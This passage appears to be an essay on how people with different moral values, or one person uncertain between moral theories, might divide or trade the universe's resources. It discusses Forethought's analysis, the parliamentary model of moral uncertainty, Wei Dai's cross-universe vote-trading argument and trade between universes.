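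If the majority took one galaxy and left the rest to the total utilitarians, the total utilitarians would lose one part in 20 billion of what they could have. The majority would do nearly as well as they could if resources beyond a single solar system add little value for them. But if value rises with the logarithm of the number of stars, one galaxy would give them only 52 per cent of what they could have. If value follows the curve 1 − 10^(−100s), where s is their share of the universe, a 2 per cent share would give them 99 per cent and leave the total utilitarians with 98 per cent. If the two groups drew lots for the whole universe at even odds instead, each could expect only 50 per cent.

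A single person who is unsure which group is right could divide the galaxies in the same way. She would secure at least 98 per cent of the value whichever view is true, and wouldn't need to put the views on a common scale. This assumes that, on each view, it doesn't matter how the other part is used. But someone who counts bads separately from goods, for instance, will care a great deal about a little suffering in the total utilitarians' galaxies.

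Division can't settle the choice between a sure small share and a chance of the whole, because there is nothing to divide until somebody has won the lottery. But people can sometimes divide risk too. Forethought lists different attitudes to risk among the reasons people might still trade in a very advanced society. Even that society might be unable to find out some things, such as whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

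Suppose two groups each hold a sure one per cent of the universe, and an expedition with a 10 per cent chance of success would give each another 49 per cent. The first group values galaxies linearly and the second values them according to the curve. If the second group gives the first its claim on the expedition in return for half of the first group's sure galaxies, the first group's expected value rises from 5.9 to 10.3 per cent of the maximum, and the second group's rises from 91 to 97 per cent. Both groups gain because the sure galaxies are safe even if the expedition fails. If failure meant extinction, the second group couldn't protect its share by trading.

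### When trade fails

Forethought is much less hopeful about trade between people whose values are all linear and who don't discount distant goods. Each group wants as many galaxies as it can get, so one group's gain is usually the other's loss. They might find a *hybrid good* that serves both sets of values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if the most efficient way to produce bliss leaves no room for wisdom, each group will do about as well by keeping its own resources as by trading.

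Similar values can make trade harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

A total utilitarian might therefore lose little to people with common-sense values but a great deal to others with linear values. Today linear values are rare and mostly belong to altruists. Forethought expects that to change as people become enormously rich, because they will soon have enough of everything with diminishing returns and will turn to whatever they still want more of, including things for themselves. As a rough guess, if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences. If *N* is 1,000 and wealth is equal, altruists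 start with about one per cent of the resources that the linear groups compete for, which they value at about one per cent of the whole.

The timing of the bargain matters for the same reason. People who bargain before they are rich may be content with goods they will soon have enough of, while people who bargain afterwards may want galaxies. The rules matter too, because a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values above everything else. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best values.

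Threats could do more damage than any of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Forethought notes that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about threats may make them more likely, and that it hasn't studied them closely itself.

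Even rare threats could do great harm if people carry them out. If executed threats turned 0.3 per cent of the universe's resources into bads, value would fall by only 0.6 per cent on the linear view, but by half on the curve 1 − 10^(−100s) with goods and bads aggregated separately. So the people whom a bargain could satisfy with the fewest resources are also the people whom threats could hurt with the fewest, unless those people let goods elsewhere make up for the bads. Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice, and aim to give a small fraction of all resources to the views that need only a little.

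### A parliament of moral views

The same kind of bargaining can take place within one person. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare a person who is unsure about ethics to a parliament. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* explains a refinement that prevents a bare majority from controlling everything. The delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, so even a small party has votes worth trading for, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. If someone is 10 per cent confident in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent confident in egoism, the few utilitarian delegates can get their way on the issues they find most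 important by giving up their influence on other issues.

This needs no common scale, because each delegate only compares how much different issues matter under his own theory. A utilitarian delegate would presumably give up many votes on ordinary matters for a few more on the fate of 20 billion galaxies. But Wei Dai noticed in 2014 that delegates could also trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another, and that this might leave the utilitarians with almost no say in ours.

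His example begins with two people, Tom and Eve, who think the universe is equally likely to be one of two sizes. It might support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations before life becomes impossible, or a number so large that writing it as a tower of exponents takes trillions of levels. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an impatient egoist. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

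Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom gains too, because money that improves the future does far more good in a much larger universe. Even if the large universe were only a thousand times the size of the small one, the $100,000 would do a hundred times as much good there as the $1 million would in the small one.

Utilitarian delegates would make the same deal, selling their votes in small universes to buy votes in large ones. On current physics we seem to live in a small one. If a person's delegates had bargained before she knew this, the delegates who care little about unused galaxies would now control her parliament. Dai asked whether she should act as though the delegates had made this deal, even if they never did. Updateless decision theory seems to imply that she should, because it still gives weight to the worlds she has since ruled out.

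This would favour the sure one per cent. The utilitarian delegates would have to give way whenever their aims conflicted with those of the delegates who think one per cent is nearly enough. They might keep most of the galaxies in a universe that was already secure, since the other delegates would have little use for them, but they couldn't insist on risking extinction to get them.

A footnote in MacAskill's series mentions a related argument as a possible reply to the claim that more is at stake on the unbounded view. Someone who held that view but didn't yet know what the world was like would want it to have the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can here, perhaps even an infinite amount. On this argument, the unbounded view should have very little influence in our world.

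### Is anyone bound by a deal she never made?

One objection is that these deals let outdated evidence govern a person's choices. Suppose her delegates once agreed that she would follow theory A if some unlikely event occurred. The event seemed unlikely because her evidence was poor, and when it occurs she has to follow A even though she is now far more confident in theory B. Someone who took Dai's worry seriously proposed that she should honour only the deals her delegates would have made with her present evidence. Tom would then owe Eve nothing, because he wouldn't have promised her anything if he had known that the universe was small. But this proposal defeats the purpose of making a deal. Few people would buy fire insurance if they knew that their house wouldn't burn down, and an insurer who excused them from paying for that reason couldn't insure anybody.

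Another reply to Dai was that a person can respond to the size of the universe without any imaginary bargain. A philanthropist who divides her money between present and future causes should give more to the future if she learns that the universe is enormous, and less if she learns that it is small. The utilitarian then has less influence here than she would in a larger universe, but her influence isn't close to zero.

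Dai wondered whether the parliament itself was the problem. Forbidding the delegates to trade would be an easy fix, but then a person could end up choosing one policy even though every one of her theories ranked another at least as high. He wasn't sure that the question of how to handle moral uncertainty has an answer. He also said that he still seemed to care about the galaxies, whatever the argument implied.

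The deal also depends on how much more a larger universe matters, and a critic doubted that everyone who cares about unused galaxies should give larger universes overwhelming weight. The problem of scale also arises here, because the average ratio depends on which universe's importance we hold fixed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a large universe matters a thousand times as much as ours and a 10 per cent chance that the two matter equally. If we fix the importance of our universe at 1, the large one matters about 900 times as much on average. If we fix the importance of the large one at 1, ours averages about 0.1, so the large one matters only about ten times as much. Tom's side of the deal looks attractive at 900 to 1, but at exactly 10 to 1 he would only break even on the terms he gave Eve.

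Dai's sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and suggests that she look for something larger to care about. If our universe is a simulation running inside a much richer one, our descendants might escape into it or persuade its inhabitants to let them in. The essay proposes that they use some of our universe's resources to find out whether this is possible and wise. If a small fraction is enough to find out, a civilisation with one per cent of the galaxies might have nearly as good a chance of reaching the richer universe as one with all of them. The essay leaves open whether a tiny chance of so large a gain should affect anyone's choices.

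### Trading with universes that exist

Tom and Eve trade across possibilities, only one of which is real. If many universes exist, their inhabitants might also trade with each other, even though they can never communicate. Each would work out what the others value and act expecting them to do the same. Dai argued in a 2024 discussion that our universe is small enough for this kind of influence to account for most of the good or harm our descendants do.

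Someone replied that if our universe is a millionth of everything that matters, people elsewhere have only a millionth as much reason to care what we do with it. Our choices would affect only a millionth of the total value, but other people would also offer us correspondingly little in return. Trade could still be very valuable if they care more about our universe than we do and we care more about theirs, but the gains would come from that difference in values, not from our universe being small.

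The reply is a good answer to the claim about influence, but it doesn't refute Dai's argument from 2014. Eve wants money equally in a small universe and a large one, while Tom wants it far more in the large one. The reply allows for this kind of difference. Two total utilitarians who gave each universe the same weight would have no such reason to trade.

*Universes can specialize*, a post from April 2026, describes another source of gains for people with linear values. Universes may differ in what they can produce efficiently. In the post's example, ours might be relatively good at producing "diamonds", which people elsewhere want, while theirs are better at producing what we want. Our descendants would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, then fill ours with whatever it is best suited to make. A commenter objected that nobody can send goods between universes. The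 author replied that the basic case requires only that people care about what exists in other universes, as the author does.

Such trade could make each galaxy more valuable without bringing the value of a small share any closer to that of the whole. Suppose a galaxy here can produce either one unit of what we want or ten of what others want, and the reverse is true of a galaxy elsewhere. If both sides specialise and exchange equally, every galaxy we hold brings us ten units instead of one. A civilisation with one per cent of the affectable universe still gets only one per cent as much as one with all of it, unless the others soon have enough of what we offer them.
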